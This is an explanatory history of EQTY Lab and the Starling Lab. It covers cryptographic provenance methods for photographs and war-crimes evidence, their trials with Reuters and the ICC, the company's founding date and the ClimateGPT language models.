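# EQTY Lab: its founding, its founders and its origins in the Starling Lab

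## The Starling Lab and its method for proving where records come from, 2018 to 2021

EQTY Lab is a company in Los Angeles and Zug, Switzerland, that sells software that keeps cryptographic records of how organisations build and run AI systems. Its chief executive, Jonathan Dotan, is also the founding director of the Starling Lab, a research centre at Stanford University and the University of Southern California (USC). The company has its origins in a method that Dotan's team there developed from 2018 for showing where photographs and video testimony came from and whether anyone had altered them.

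### Hashes, signatures, addresses and ledgers

Anyone with editing software can change a digital photograph, its date or the name attached to it. Starling Lab's *Image authentication* describes a further problem: social media platforms strip out the descriptive data that a camera or news agency put into the file. A record's provenance is its documented history: who made it, when, with what, and what anyone has done to it since. Archivists and courts kept such histories on paper long before computers. The Starling Lab set out to keep them using a few computing techniques that others had invented.

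The most basic tool is the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. A computer stores a photograph as a long string of numbers, and a hash function reduces that string to a fixed length, typically a few dozen characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but even a slight change to the file gives a hash that bears no resemblance to the original. With a sound hash function, there is no known practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Dotan and Phillips, in *The Dangerous Rise of "Alternative" Facts*, compare the hash to a seal on an envelope. The comparison is limited, because a hash does not stop anyone from altering the file and reveals the change only to someone who has the original hash to compare.

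A forger could still alter a picture, compute a new hash and circulate the two together. Digital signatures guard against this. The signer holds a secret key, which is a very long number, and a program combines it with the hash to produce a code. Anyone can check the code with a matching public key, without learning the secret one. *Who took this photo?*, by Hypha, a technology co-operative whose members worked at the lab, states that hashes prove content integrity and signatures prove authorship. Strictly, a signature shows only which key was used to sign the data, so somebody who stole a photographer's key could sign pictures as that photographer.

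An ordinary web address points to a location, and whoever runs the server there can replace the file at any time. Content-addressed storage uses the file's own hash as its address. IPFS, a peer-to-peer system from the company Protocol Labs, works this way. A user requests the file with a given hash (its "content identifier"), any computer with a copy can supply it, and the user's software hashes what arrives to check that it is the right file. VentureBeat's *Project Starling uses technology to preserve authenticity of Capitol riot images* explained that a dishonest supplier cannot pass off a different file. The address works only as long as someone keeps a copy of the file.

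Dates come from a public ledger, an append-only record that many computers keep in common, such as Bitcoin's blockchain. Once someone has written a hash to the ledger, no single participant can quietly remove or backdate the entry. The picture itself need not go on the ledger, so it can stay private. The entry shows that the file existed by a certain time, but not when it was created, which might have been years earlier.

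### From a film to a research centre

Dotan, the lab's founding director, had a background in film and policy. He took a master's degree in international relations at Oxford. According to his biography at Blockchain@UBC, a research group at the University of British Columbia, he began his career at the Office of the High Representative in Bosnia. The biography calls this a United Nations office, but the Dayton peace agreement of 1995 created it as a separate international body. Fast Company Middle East's *Inside Starling Lab, a moonshot project* says instead that he started as an engineer at a start-up and then worked in the mailroom of a talent agency. Both sources say he later worked at the Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade body. He went on to work in private equity and at several software companies of his own, then joined HBO's comedy "Silicon Valley" as a consultant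 and stayed on as a writer and producer.

There are two broadly compatible accounts of where the idea for Starling came from. In an interview with Filecoin (2020), Dotan traced it to "The Last Goodbye", a virtual-reality film about a Holocaust survivor that he co-produced for the USC Shoah Foundation, which records and keeps the testimony of genocide survivors. While archiving the film, Dotan learned from the foundation's chief technology officer, Sam Gustman, that it stored its roughly 55,000 testimonies in three facilities around the world. Dotan thought that many more computers could hold copies. Fast Company Middle East begins its account with the television series, whose writers worked a decentralised internet into the plot. Two Stanford professors who advised the show, Tsachy Weissman and Dan Boneh, persuaded Dotan to apply for a fellowship at Stanford's blockchain centre, where the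 project took shape with their help.

Starling Lab's *About Us* says the research programme began in October 2018 as a joint initiative of Stanford's Department of Electrical Engineering and the USC Shoah Foundation. Dotan met Protocol Labs that same year, at a conference on the decentralised web organised by the Internet Archive. Filecoin's *Starling Lab* (2021) counts "nearly three years" of joint work before June 2021, which is consistent with a start in the second half of 2018. For most of that time Starling was a project with no dedicated staff, and *Technology for Truth* (2020), a page of the USC Shoah Foundation's annual report, still described it as a pilot.

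The two institutions launched the Starling Lab publicly on 10 June 2021 at RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology, with an initial $2 million for full-time staff and fellowships. According to *USC Shoah Foundation and Stanford University Reveal The Starling Lab* (2021), the press release on TMCnet, the money was part of a multi-year commitment from Protocol Labs and the Filecoin Foundation for the Decentralized Web, a charity within the Filecoin project. The charity's own announcement, however, counts the whole $2 million as its donation. In VentureBeat's *USC and Stanford launch Starling Lab to protect human rights with decentralization*, Dotan said the lab was looking to hire five people at first.

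Weissman, a professor of electrical engineering, became faculty director at Stanford. His counterpart at USC was Stephen Smith, then executive director of the Shoah Foundation. The lab later listed Weissman, Boneh, Gustman and Beth Van Schaack as faculty leaders. Boneh had worked with Dotan on the cryptography, and Van Schaack, a human-rights lawyer at Stanford, was the founding chair of the lab's law programme.

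The lab's funders had an interest in what it built. Protocol Labs created both IPFS and Filecoin, a network that pays computer owners in its own cryptocurrency to store other people's files, and the lab's storage step relied on both. The company was open about this. In *Starling Lab* (2021), a case study by Protocol Labs and the Filecoin Foundation for the Decentralized Web for the launch, Protocol Labs manager Colin Evran looked forward to the lab helping conventional companies preserve valuable data with "decentralized technologies like Filecoin and IPFS". Dotan told Fast Company Middle East that the grant did not require the lab to use Filecoin, and the lab also used systems from other suppliers, including IBM and Hedera. But it later ran what Starling Lab's *History Lab* calls the first academic Filecoin storage node.

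Several of the fullest early accounts of Starling also appeared on the funders' websites. Dotan claimed there that IPFS and Filecoin together are "far more difficult to hack than a centralized system", but this is best read as a supplier's view of its product. The conflict of interest mostly concerns the choice of storage. It has little bearing on the hashes and signatures, since anyone can recompute a hash without using Filecoin.

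### Capture, store, verify

The lab calls its method the Starling Framework and divides it into three steps. The first is capture, where hashing and signing a file early leaves less time for anyone to tamper with it unnoticed. Starling Lab's *Starling Framework* calls the point where this protection begins the "root of trust" and recommends placing it in hardware, ideally in the camera's sensor or in a phone's secure enclave, a part of the processor designed to keep its code and data isolated from the rest of the phone.

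At that moment the capture app records the time, date and location along with the image. In one early trial with the news agency Reuters, it also took readings from the phone's barometer and gyroscope. In the 2020 interview, Dotan described two hashes for each picture, one of the image and one of this accompanying data. The lab wanted photographers to decide what went into the record, because a precise location can lead a hostile government to a source.

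In the storage step, copies go to several independent places. Starling Lab's *Authenticity by Design* argues that any single registry requires complete trust in whoever runs it, so there should be several copies and several registrations. The lab's prototype for the 2020 presidential transition stored sets of photographs long-term on Filecoin and served the ones chosen for publication through IPFS. It recorded caption changes and other edits to the accompanying data on a private ledger on IBM's cloud, and timestamped each entry on Hedera, a public ledger.

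Filecoin also requires each storage provider to complete a new calculation every 24 hours, which it can finish only if it still has all the data it promised to keep. This is an advantage over an unattended hard drive, whose failure can go unnoticed for years. But Filecoin's main network had been live for only 19 days when the team began uploading, according to Starling Lab's *Three challenges of our digital age*. Using Filecoin also ties the survival of the copies stored there to the price of a cryptocurrency. Dotan estimated that, depending on that price, the rewards might pay for about 20 years of storage for the Shoah Foundation's archive. The foundation kept its other copies of the archive.

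Verification is the last step, and it may happen years later and be done by someone with no connection to the photographer. The checker computes the hash of their copy and compares it with the registered one, tests the signature against the public key, and looks up the date of the ledger entry. If the picture has been edited, the checker also needs the log of changes. The checker can also consult statements from people who have examined the picture.

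Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a queue outside a polling station with the lab's prototype, which ran on an HTC Exodus 1 phone. The app, which the Taipei start-up Numbers Protocol built on an open-source library called ProofMode, pairs the image with the sensor readings and computes the image's hash. HTC's firmware then signs the hash inside the secure enclave, which the Android operating system cannot access. The picture goes to the newsroom, copies go to the storage networks, and the hash goes onto a ledger with that day's date. A year later, a reader downloads a copy and runs the same hash function. If the result matches the hash on the ledger, the image file has not changed since it was registered.

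If someone changes a single pixel in the sky, raising its red value from 141 to 142, no human eye could see the difference, but the hash will be completely different. It might now begin b41c, and a reader who compares it with the original hash will see that they don't match. The altered picture also has a different address on IPFS, so a request for the original will never return it. The forger can register the altered version too, but only with a later date and a different key.

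The hash test detects any change to an image file, but it does not show which pixel changed or whether anyone meant harm. Shrinking a picture to fit a web page breaks the match, just as painting a person out of it does. Because news desks routinely crop and brighten photographs, nearly all published ones would fail a test based on the hash alone, so the lab put much weight on recording edits. It tested a trial version of Adobe's Photoshop that writes a log of changes into the image file, so that a reader can trace the published version back to the original.

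### An unaltered record and a true one

This method can show that a file is the same as the one somebody registered, but not that the scene was real or the caption true. If the photographer points the same phone at a staged scuffle, or at a good print of a fabricated picture, the app will still hash, sign and register the photo. If the caption under the polling-station photograph reads "voters turned away" and nobody was turned away, the hash can show only that the false caption hasn't been changed.

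The accompanying data has a similar weakness, because a signature over a location protects only the reading that the phone took, which may be wrong. Starling Lab acknowledged that the owner of a "jailbroken" phone, one with the maker's restrictions removed, can feed it a fake position. It also cautioned that it had tested whether the systems worked together, but that nobody had tried to break into the hand-offs between them. For old recordings, the guarantee begins only at registration. Registering a 1998 interview in 2021 shows that nobody has changed it since 2021, but a historian still depends on the archive's own care for the 23 years before that.

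Some of the promotion around the lab ignored these distinctions. In its 2020 report, the Shoah Foundation promised files that "cannot be copied or faked", although the storage step works by copying them. Marta Belcher, who chaired the board of the Filecoin charity, told VentureBeat that the technology "gives you the ability to verify the truth of a matter". The lab's own technical writing was more careful. *Image authentication* argues that pictures with cryptographic seals are not necessarily more authentic than pictures without them, and that both depend on photographers and publishers acting in good faith.

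The lab's favourite example also shows a limit of its method. In January 2017 Reuters published side-by-side photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's first inauguration and at Donald Trump's. Trump's press secretary accused the media of framing such images to make the crowd look small, and supporters added that the Trump picture had been taken too early in the day. Dotan and Phillips suggest that cryptographic seals could perhaps have answered many of these questions. That is plausible for the complaint about timing, since a signed and promptly registered timestamp is good evidence of when a picture was taken. But a hash cannot show what lay outside the frame, so it could not have settled the complaint about framing. For that, Dotan and Phillips themselves point to other evidence, including pictures from several vantage points and a time-lapse video of the whole event.

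The lab planned to gather more context and more witnesses for each record. It did not claim that cryptography could settle what happened, and Dotan told VentureBeat in early 2021 that the project was "definitely not a silver bullet". Under the framework, several organisations can have their own experts examine a piece of footage, and each publishes its findings on a ledger of its choice, so that no single body decides what is true. Walker (2024), in *The Starling Lab Framework*, describes the lab also taking statements from people who were present at the time of recording. Readers then weigh all of this evidence themselves.

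Additional witnesses help because several independent people are less likely to be wrong, or to lie, in the same way. But a signed statement has the same limit as a signed photograph, since the signature establishes what the witness said but not whether it was true. *Authenticity by Design* therefore calls for reputation systems that allow for more than one point of view, to help readers judge whose assessments are reliable. It also calls for people in danger to be able to work under pseudonyms and reveal the underlying material once it is safe. These two proposals are in tension because readers have little basis for judging a witness whose name and record are hidden, and in a war zone the witness who most needs to stay hidden may be the only one.

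## Tests of the method in journalism, archives and war-crimes evidence, 2020 to 2023

### Reuters, from Washington to eastern Ukraine

From 4 November 2020 to 20 January 2021, Reuters photographers tried the lab's prototype while covering the transition from Donald Trump to Joe Biden, including the attack on the Capitol. Reuters and the lab published the pictures in February 2021 as "78 Days", an online archive that, by VentureBeat's count, held 250 photographs. According to PetaPixel's *Photo Archive of U.S. Pres. Transition First to Be Authenticated by CAI* (2021), it was the first archive to meet the standard of the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that wants each image file to contain the picture's history.

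Anyone could look up that history by clicking a small "i" in the corner of a picture, which brought up the photographer's name, the location and the identifiers of the stored copies. A further click led to the full record on a website called Verify. Fast Company Middle East observed that people still believed antifa activists, rather than Trump supporters, had stormed the building. That dispute was about who was in the pictures rather than whether anyone had altered the files.

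The equipment was also awkward to use. Each camera had to connect over Wi-Fi to the phone that did the signing. Basile Simon, now the lab's director, recounts in *Reuters and Canon Deploy Verifiable Photo Newswire* that crowded networks disrupted the connection, and that a camera connected to the phone could not also go online to send pictures to the desk. The set-up could handle only single shots, not bursts or video. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* also reports that batteries drained and that managing two devices was a strain in a conflict zone.

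Canon, Reuters and the lab spent three years moving the signing into the camera. Canon's engineers wrote new firmware for the EOS R3 and gave each prototype its own secret key at the factory. When it took a picture, the camera hashed the pixels together with the time, date and location, signed the result and attached the signature to the image file. The photojournalist Violeta Santos Moura carried one of six prototypes in eastern Ukraine in March and April 2023. Her pictures went by Wi-Fi to a picture-desk server, where the lab's software copied them and checked each signature against the camera's public key. Encrypted copies then went to IPFS, Filecoin and Storj, another storage network spread over many computers, and the lab registered the pictures on Bitcoin and several smaller ledgers.

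The newsroom software caused more trouble than the camera. Reuters managed its pictures in a program called FotoWeb, which rewrote part of each file's descriptive data on upload, changing its hash before any editor had worked on the picture. FotoWeb also kept no earlier versions. The lab worked around this by logging every change in a separate private database and anchoring those entries to the Hedera ledger. The published file carried its edit history in C2PA format, an industry standard for embedding such records.

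Thomson Reuters' *Reuters new proof of concept employs authentication system* (2023) presented the trial as a demonstration that news organisations could certify their images. Reuters' *Preserving trust in photojournalism through authentication technology* is more open about the drawbacks. Signing took extra processing time, which made it harder for Moura to get good pictures under pressure, and the added steps significantly slowed delivery to customers. Because of the risks to people in a war zone, only two of the photographs and their records became public, so outsiders could test very little of the system.

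Special cameras have since become less necessary. In a 2025 note, Simon pointed out that Sony, Leica and Google now sell devices with signing built in.

### Testimonies and a photograph from 1992

The lab also applied its method to old recordings in the USC Shoah Foundation's archive, which holds about 115,000 hours of video. The first test file was a 1998 interview with Anita Lasker-Wallfisch, an Auschwitz survivor who played the cello in the camp orchestra. For each testimony, the team checks that the file has not decayed, then computes a hash covering the recording and its accompanying data. When Fast Company Middle East visited the project, four Filecoin storage providers held a low-resolution copy of the archive, and a 15-week upload of a high-resolution copy to 20 providers was under way.

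The foundation had a practical reason to want more copies. About a decade earlier, a commercial cloud company it used went out of business, and the administrators removed the machines with the foundation's data still on them.

It is less clear how much of the archive has reached the new system. Filecoin's *The Starling Lab* reports that more than 56,000 testimonies have been uploaded, and Starling Lab's *Distributed Storage* describes an archive of 55,000 as permanently preserved. But Starling Lab's history page lists only "parts of" the archive among the collections on the lab's own Filecoin node at USC. These statements are compatible if other providers hold the rest, though the history page does not name those providers.

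The investigation for Rolling Stone's "The DJ and the War Crimes" used more of the method. In 1992 the photojournalist Ron Haviv photographed a paramilitary soldier in Bijeljina, Bosnia, swinging his boot over civilians who did not survive. Deniers called the picture staged, and in 2014 it resurfaced online with a caption that falsely identified the man as a Ukrainian soldier. Reporters led by Sophia Jones of the Starling Lab worked for 11 months to identify him. Rose reports in *Creating the First Cryptographic Archive for a War Crimes Investigation* that the resulting collection contains nearly 2,000 documents, 40 key images and 183 archived web pages.

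A Canon camera scanned Haviv's slides, and an HTC phone connected to it hashed and signed each scan. The signatures date from the scanning, so the link back to 1992 depends on Haviv, who confirmed on video which slides were his originals. The lab registered the files on Bitcoin, Avalanche and LikeCoin and stored them on the same three networks that it later used for the Canon trial. Readers could open a certificate for each item and follow links to the ledger entries.

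The reporters had found the unit's payroll records unprotected on United Nations servers, and wanted to black out the names of cooks and drivers who had no part in the killings. Blacking out a name changes the file's hash, and publishing the original for comparison would expose the name. Trisha Datta, a doctoral student of Dan Boneh's at Stanford, solved this with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone verify a statement about a hidden file without seeing the file. Her proof showed that the published page matched the original except for black boxes over particular pixels. Unlike with a log of edits, the person checking does not need to trust whoever made the changes.

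The reporters identified the soldier as a man who had since become a well-known DJ. They needed current pictures of him, and the most promising local freelancer would work only anonymously. The freelancer photographed the DJ performing in Novi Sad, Serbia, using the free ProofMode app. Because he used an ordinary phone, he looked like any other guest. He uploaded the signed images from his car. Hours after publication the DJ made his Instagram account private, but the team had already archived most of it.

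Local prosecutors reopened the case within days, according to Rose, who credits the cryptographic archive with helping. The archive saved material that might have vanished. But the story's new fact, a name, came from 11 months of reporting, and Rose does not indicate that the prosecutors relied on the hashes.

### Five schools in Kharkiv

The lab's most ambitious test was a dossier for the International Criminal Court (ICC) on Russian attacks on schools in Kharkiv, Ukraine's second-largest city. Hala Systems, a social enterprise known for a system that warned Syrian civilians of airstrikes, was the lab's main partner on the dossier and later became a partner of EQTY Lab. Hala handled the legal work, and Ashley Jordana, its associate director of accountability, led the drafting. Simon, then the lab's new accountability lead, guided the technical work.

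They started from a list of Telegram posts about the assault on the city between 2 and 16 March 2022, compiled by Michael Sheldon, a researcher at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab in Washington. Simon explains in *New Evidence Techniques Document Bombed Ukrainian Schools For ICC* that keyword searches narrowed the material to 144 posts that showed artillery fire in places the monitors could locate with some confidence. Hala's lawyers chose incidents from these posts that involved schools, which the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, protects from deliberate attack unless they are military objectives. The dossier covers five attacks.

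For each post, the team used open-source tools from Webrecorder to save the whole page, with working links, so that an investigator could browse it offline. Both organisations then signed the saved page with the certificates that secure their own websites, so that someone checking it could see that each had vouched for it. The hashes went onto the Avalanche and LikeCoin ledgers. Encrypted copies of the files went to Filecoin, Storj and a conventional data centre run by the hosting company OVH. Anyone could look up a hash, but only someone who had the files, such as the prosecutor's staff, could check them against it.

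USC Shoah Foundation's *Starling Lab and Hala Systems file Cryptographic Submission of Evidence* (2022) lists seven ledgers, while Simon names two. Companies behind four of the seven joined the project's alliance on the day of the announcement to contribute expertise and resources. Early support came from the Filecoin charity and the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt five months later. A second ledger is useful in case the first shuts down. Further ledgers add little to the evidence, and the project's backers probably had some influence on how many were used.

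Much of the remaining work was ordinary investigation. *A crypto-based dossier could help prove Russia committed war crimes*, a CNN report by Horowitz, describes the team vetting sources, matching photographs to locations and looking for corroboration from the United Nations and Human Rights Watch. The team also archived a message from a pro-Russian group claiming that Ukraine's Azov Battalion had been using School 17. If that were true, the school might have been a lawful target, so the message was potential evidence for the defence. The dossier argues that the claim is false, and has to use conventional means to do so.

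The partners sent the roughly 100-page dossier to the ICC prosecutor on 10 June 2022, though *Project Dokaz*, a later Starling Lab timeline, puts it in May. The dossier relied entirely on material already online. To get closer views of the damage, the team hired people in Kharkiv to photograph School 17 and School 35 with ProofMode on Android phones. They sent the pictures to the lab over the encrypted messenger Signal, and the lab placed each one on a satellite map showing the photographer's position and the camera's direction. A filing built around these photographs followed on 17 January 2023.

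The USC Shoah Foundation told readers that prosecutors could prove the data untouched "from the field to the courtroom". This was too strong for the June dossier, whose protection began when the team archived a post. By then somebody had already uploaded the picture to Telegram, which routinely strips out the camera's own data. The cryptographic record showed only that a copy of the post existed by a certain date, that two named organisations vouched for it, and that nobody has altered it since. That could matter a great deal if the original disappears. Only the January photographs had a record that went back to the phone that took them.

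### What a court would still need

There is no known ruling by the ICC or any other court on the dossier or its cryptographic record. Both filings were communications under Article 15 of the Rome Statute, which go to the prosecutor, not a judge. Judges would consider the material only if prosecutors used it in a case. The team briefed investigators in the prosecutor's office and spoke with the court's IT staff. Simon reports that the prosecutor's office was unfamiliar with the techniques.

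Shortly before the June filing, Dotan (2022), in *Trustless Evidence*, warned that citizens' pictures of the war were "not guaranteed to be admissible in court" and proposed the lab's method as a remedy. But admissibility was not the main obstacle at the ICC, because the court has no formal requirement for authentication or chain of custody. *Toward Cybersecurity Standards for Digital Evidence at the ICC* (Quick, 2026) explains this and adds that the judges have wide freedom to admit material and decide its weight. Simon calls the lab's additions "not strictly necessary today" but argues that trials may come decades later, when convincing fakes are easy to make and a record made in 2022 will look stronger than a bare video. Quick wants the court to give more weight to evidence with hashes and custody logs while still admitting evidence without them, a change that would help the dossier.

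Kelly Matheson, a human-rights attorney, called the method extremely useful but told Horowitz that prosecutors would also need evidence of who carried out the attacks and with what intent.

The dossier came closest to official recognition at the United Nations. Starling Lab's *Starling-Hala joint legal methodology recognised by UN Human Rights Council* (2023) reports that Farida Shaheed, the special rapporteur on education, cited the two organisations' work as an emerging good practice in her report to the council. That citation falls well short of a judge's finding that the evidence is reliable.

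Judges may also want a person to question. The lab and Hala anticipated this. Starling Lab's *Supervisory Testimony as a Novel Tool for Accountability* (2021) concedes that hashes and ledgers may not replace the people who collected the evidence, some of whom will be in danger or out of reach by the time of a trial. The partners proposed that one supervisor, who had trained the observers and followed their work, could testify for dozens of them. This protects witnesses and gives the defence someone to cross-examine, but the supervisor may never have been at the scene. A more recent Starling Lab dispatch, *This Isn't Our First Rodeo*, relays a suggestion from the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn that American judges could guard against deepfakes by letting witnesses authenticate a recording only if they were present at the events it shows. Under that rule, a supervisor who was not there could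 not authenticate the observers' recordings.

In July 2025 Simon played the expert witness in a mock war-crimes hearing for barristers in London. The evidence included a video with C2PA data, which Starling Lab's *Training British Barristers in Interrogating Authenticated Digital Evidence* (2025) describes as "presently untested in judicial settings". The barristers focused on how easily someone could remove the data and how hard it is to obtain a signing certificate. Simon had deliberately left a weakness in the expert report, which did not check in detail the signing certificate of a second organisation that claimed to have verified the video. Simon later thought this was too subtle for people new to the subject. In a real trial, a defence team without its own expert might miss such a gap. Simon had raised a related concern about the Kharkiv work, that tools too costly or complex for the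 other side to use could make a trial less fair.

### The lab since 2023

The lab has continued to archive material for investigators, including more than 9,000 web pages and Telegram posts for a cross-border investigation in 2025. It now puts more of its effort into generative AI. In January 2026 it published guidance with the Fénix Foundation on handling evidence that AI may have affected. Starling Lab's *News & Media* describes a prototype "nutrition label" to show audiences what is synthetic in a piece of media.

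Dotan also teaches the method at Stanford with the journalist Ann Grimes, in an electrical engineering course called "Authenticity by Design" (EE292J). The course began as a one-unit seminar in spring 2024 and became a three-unit class a year later. Starling Lab's *Courses* lists it again for spring 2026. Dotan remains the lab's founding director, while Simon is director and Mike Caronna is deputy director.

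## How EQTY Lab was founded, and by whom, 2022 to 2025

Dotan started EQTY Lab while the Starling Lab was still testing its method on news photographs and war-crimes evidence. The company most likely dates from 2022, but there is no known public trace of it before November 2023.

### The founding date

The founding date of 2022 comes mainly from company directories. Filecoin's *EQTY Lab*, an entry in a jobs directory for businesses connected to the storage network, gives that year, as does NSFOCUS's *RSAC 2025 Innovation Sandbox* (2025), a profile by a cybersecurity vendor. Neither gives a month or cites a document, and both may repeat what the company told people. Humantic AI's *Jonathan Dotan*, a profile compiled by software for salespeople, dates his role as founder from February 2022, but nothing else supports the month.

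EQTY Lab (2024) pointed to roughly the same period when it released Verifiable Compute, its system for recording AI training and use, on 18 December 2024. It credited "two years of intensive research", which puts the start of the work at about the end of 2022. The research may have begun some months after the company was founded, or before the company existed.

Dotan's speaker biographies from early 2023 do not mention EQTY Lab. In January he spoke at Hedera's venue in Davos, during the World Economic Forum, about Starling's work with UNITED24, the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform. His biography for the event mentions only the Starling Lab, as does CoinDesk's biography of him for that year's Consensus conference. In January 2024 he returned to Davos for another Hedera panel, and his biography described him as founder and chief executive of a "stealth startup".

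A company in stealth avoids publicity, usually to keep its plans from competitors, so a founder's silence in 2023 does not rule out a start in 2022. Besides, Dotan was in Davos to talk about Starling and would have had little reason to mention an unannounced business.

The earliest dated legal record of the company is a set of six US trademark applications it filed on 25 November 2023, five days before COP28, the United Nations climate conference, opened in Dubai. The company was about to present its first project there, a family of language models called ClimateGPT. *EQTY LAB Trademark*, a copy of the official US record for the company's name, gives 29 December 2023 as the date of first use. That cannot be the founding date either, because the company's engineers had already worked on ClimateGPT. The application for the name lapsed in June 2025, after the company failed to file a statement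 that it was using the name. The trademark office revived the application that August and registered the name on 26 May 2026.

It is also unclear when the company came out of stealth. It announced ClimateGPT under its own name on 18 January 2024, the same week that Dotan's biography called it a stealth startup. But Tina Morrison, who joined the company a year later, puts the end of stealth in December 2024 (Morrison 2025, *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*). The dates probably differ because Morrison was describing the launch of the company's hardware-based product, whereas ClimateGPT was a joint project in which EQTY Lab had a supporting part.

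### A Swiss company run from Los Angeles

EQTY Lab AG, at Gartenstrasse 6 in Zug, owns the trademarks. AG stands for *Aktiengesellschaft*, a Swiss company limited by shares, which comes into legal existence when it enters the commercial register. None of the directories, press releases or trademark records gives the date EQTY Lab was registered. The trademark filings show only that the company existed by 25 November 2023. If it entered the register in 2023, the founding year of 2022 given in the directories would refer to when Dotan began work.

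EQTY Lab's management appears to be American. The company issues its press releases from Los Angeles, and NSFOCUS places its headquarters there. Filecoin's directory lists an office in Menlo Park, next to Stanford, and a staff of 11 to 50.

The trademark filings also give some idea of the early plans. Gleanmark's *EQTY Lab AG* lists names for a media business serving artists and for a life-sciences business covering drug development and patient care. Several descriptions mention software for the "collective governance" of data and AI, meaning that people would jointly decide how a system uses what they contribute. Dotan's January 2024 biography described the more ambitious goal of using cryptography to reinvent the corporate form. A seventh application, in April 2024, was for "Shift Left Governance", a slogan for building compliance into AI development from the start, which is closer to what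 a large company's legal department might buy.

### ClimateGPT

Dotan told Axios (2024) that ClimateGPT grew out of a conversation at the World Economic Forum's 2022 meeting. (Axios printed "ChatGPT", evidently a slip.) Daniel Erasmus, who runs the data company Erasmus.AI, dated the idea to three years before the launch, or about the start of 2021. Both could be right if Erasmus had the idea first and Dotan joined later. The partners developed ClimateGPT between August and December 2023 and installed a first version at a solar plant in Abu Dhabi during COP28. On 18 January 2024 they released the models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

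Erasmus.AI supplied the text. AppTek, a language-technology company, trained the models with researchers from RWTH Aachen University, and EQTY Lab handled the cryptographic record. A new non-profit, the Endowment for Climate Intelligence, released the result. It promised to put revenue from commercial use back into the project and give qualified researchers free access.

Thulke, Gao and colleagues (2024) describe five language models in *ClimateGPT*. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large amount of text. During training, a program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. The team made three of the models by further training Meta's Llama 2, in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, on 4.2 billion tokens of climate text, including scientific papers and reports from the Intergovernmental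 Panel on Climate Change. They trained the other two, each with 7 billion parameters, from scratch on about 300 billion tokens, most of them from news. To compare two approaches, they included the climate text in one model's initial training and trained the other on it only afterwards.

Next, people wrote just over 10,000 example questions about climate, with good answers. Most came from 99 annotators without specialist training, and fewer than 500 came from climate scientists or from interviews with one, the Stanford ecologist David Lobell. The finished system looks up relevant documents before it answers so it can cite them. It can give separate answers from the viewpoints of natural science, economics and social science.

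The 7-billion-parameter version of ClimateGPT based on Llama 2 scored 77.1 on a weighted average of climate tests. Meta's own chat version of Llama 2, with ten times as many parameters, scored 77.0. This good result for a small model is the basis for the claim of tenfold efficiency in AppTek's *Announcing ClimateGPT* (2024). The two models trained from scratch scored only 46.2 and 42.1, while plain Llama 2 of the same size scored 62.6 before any climate training. Each from-scratch model also took about 90 times as much processor time as the small Llama-based one.

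The publicity emphasised the weaker approach. AppTek's announcement promoted a "groundbreaking" 7-billion-parameter model with over 300 billion "climate-specific tokens". Hedera's *EQTY Lab Brings Open Source AI Integrity Framework to Hugging Face Community* (2024) used the same figure. The paper reports 4.2 billion tokens of climate text, about a seventieth of that. NSFOCUS later repeated the larger number and added that training ran mainly on electricity from the Abu Dhabi solar plant, but Thulke and colleagues say the power was hydroelectric, and AppTek places the computers in Washington State. These mistakes make NSFOCUS a less reliable source for the founding year.

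The team also asked seven climate researchers to rate how three of the models answered 50 questions, on a scale from −2 to 2. The largest Llama-based model averaged 1.0, the smallest 0.6 and a model trained from scratch 0.2. The researchers found two, four and five invented claims respectively. They did not rate any competing system and had written some of the training examples, so the ratings are more useful for ranking the three models than for judging how good they are.

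### What the lineage record let a user check

AppTek states that EQTY Lab's software registered the "entire AI lifecycle" on Hedera and preserved the model's data on IPFS and Filecoin. The Starling Lab had used the same ledger and storage networks for photographs. A web page called the lineage explorer let users look through the training steps. Dotan told The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, that users could use it to verify where the training data came from and which code the developers had used for fine-tuning (Alomar, *ADQ and Swiss AI firm EQTY Lab partner to propel climate solutions*).

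None of these accounts gives the technical details, but the general principle is the same as for Starling's photographs. A user who has checked a downloaded model against its registered hash can follow the record back to the datasets and training steps that the developers listed. If the developers retrain the model, the new version needs a new entry, so Axios could describe the result as a public ledger of changes to the model.

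Like a photograph's caption, the record can be wrong, since a developer could leave out an embarrassing dataset or list one that the training run never used. Checking a dataset's entry also requires a copy of the dataset. AppTek's announcement lists the model, the paper and the lineage explorer as released, but not the 300-billion-token corpus, so outsiders probably could not check the corpus's entries.

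Users could also trace an individual answer to its sources. This separate check relied on the document search that AppTek's researchers had built and would have worked without a ledger, but reports of the launch tended to present the two features together. Dotan went further in his interview with Alomar, explaining, by Alomar's account, that the software "guarantees the integrity of the model's outputs". A record of how a model was made cannot guarantee that its answers are right, and the seven researchers had found invented claims in the answers of all three models they rated.

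The paper has very little about EQTY Lab's contribution. None of its ten sections covers the cryptographic record, so readers depend on press releases and Dotan's interviews for information about it. The short passage on transparency instead reports that the team gave itself 69 points out of 100 on an openness index developed at Stanford, or 62 under a revised method.

### ADQ and the company's money

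ADQ, an investment and holding company in Abu Dhabi, was among the project's first backers. Thulke and colleagues thank it for a grant, along with Hedera, the energy company TAQA, the renewable-energy developer Masdar, Etihad Rail and the exhibitions business ADNEC. The size of the grant is not public. Further Ventures, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, coordinated the sponsorship and worked with EQTY Lab on the platform's design.

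The first corporate users AppTek announced were TAQA, Etihad Rail, ADNEC and Masdar. All four had helped pay for the development and belonged to ADQ's portfolio. This is reasonable for a pilot, but it is weak evidence that a customer with no stake in the project would have bought the system.

In October 2024 ADQ and EQTY Lab announced a partnership to use EQTY Lab's main product, the AI Integrity Suite, with ClimateGPT. Alomar dates their collaboration to 2023 but gives no contract value. She reports that Masdar was using ClimateGPT to analyse new renewable-energy technologies and help write articles, and that ADNEC had built a research library with it. ADQ and the four companies were to be the first in the United Arab Emirates to deploy the technology, although AppTek had already announced most of them as users in January. Dotan told her that ClimateGPT was a specialised tool for senior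 analysts and scientists, and that he did not expect millions of people to use it.

Hedera helped pay for ClimateGPT, supplied the ledger and hosted the session in Davos where EQTY Lab announced the release. The press contact on that announcement had an address at Swirlds Labs, the company that developed Hedera's software. When Hedera's co-founder Leemon Baird praised the integration there, he was speaking as a sponsor and supplier.

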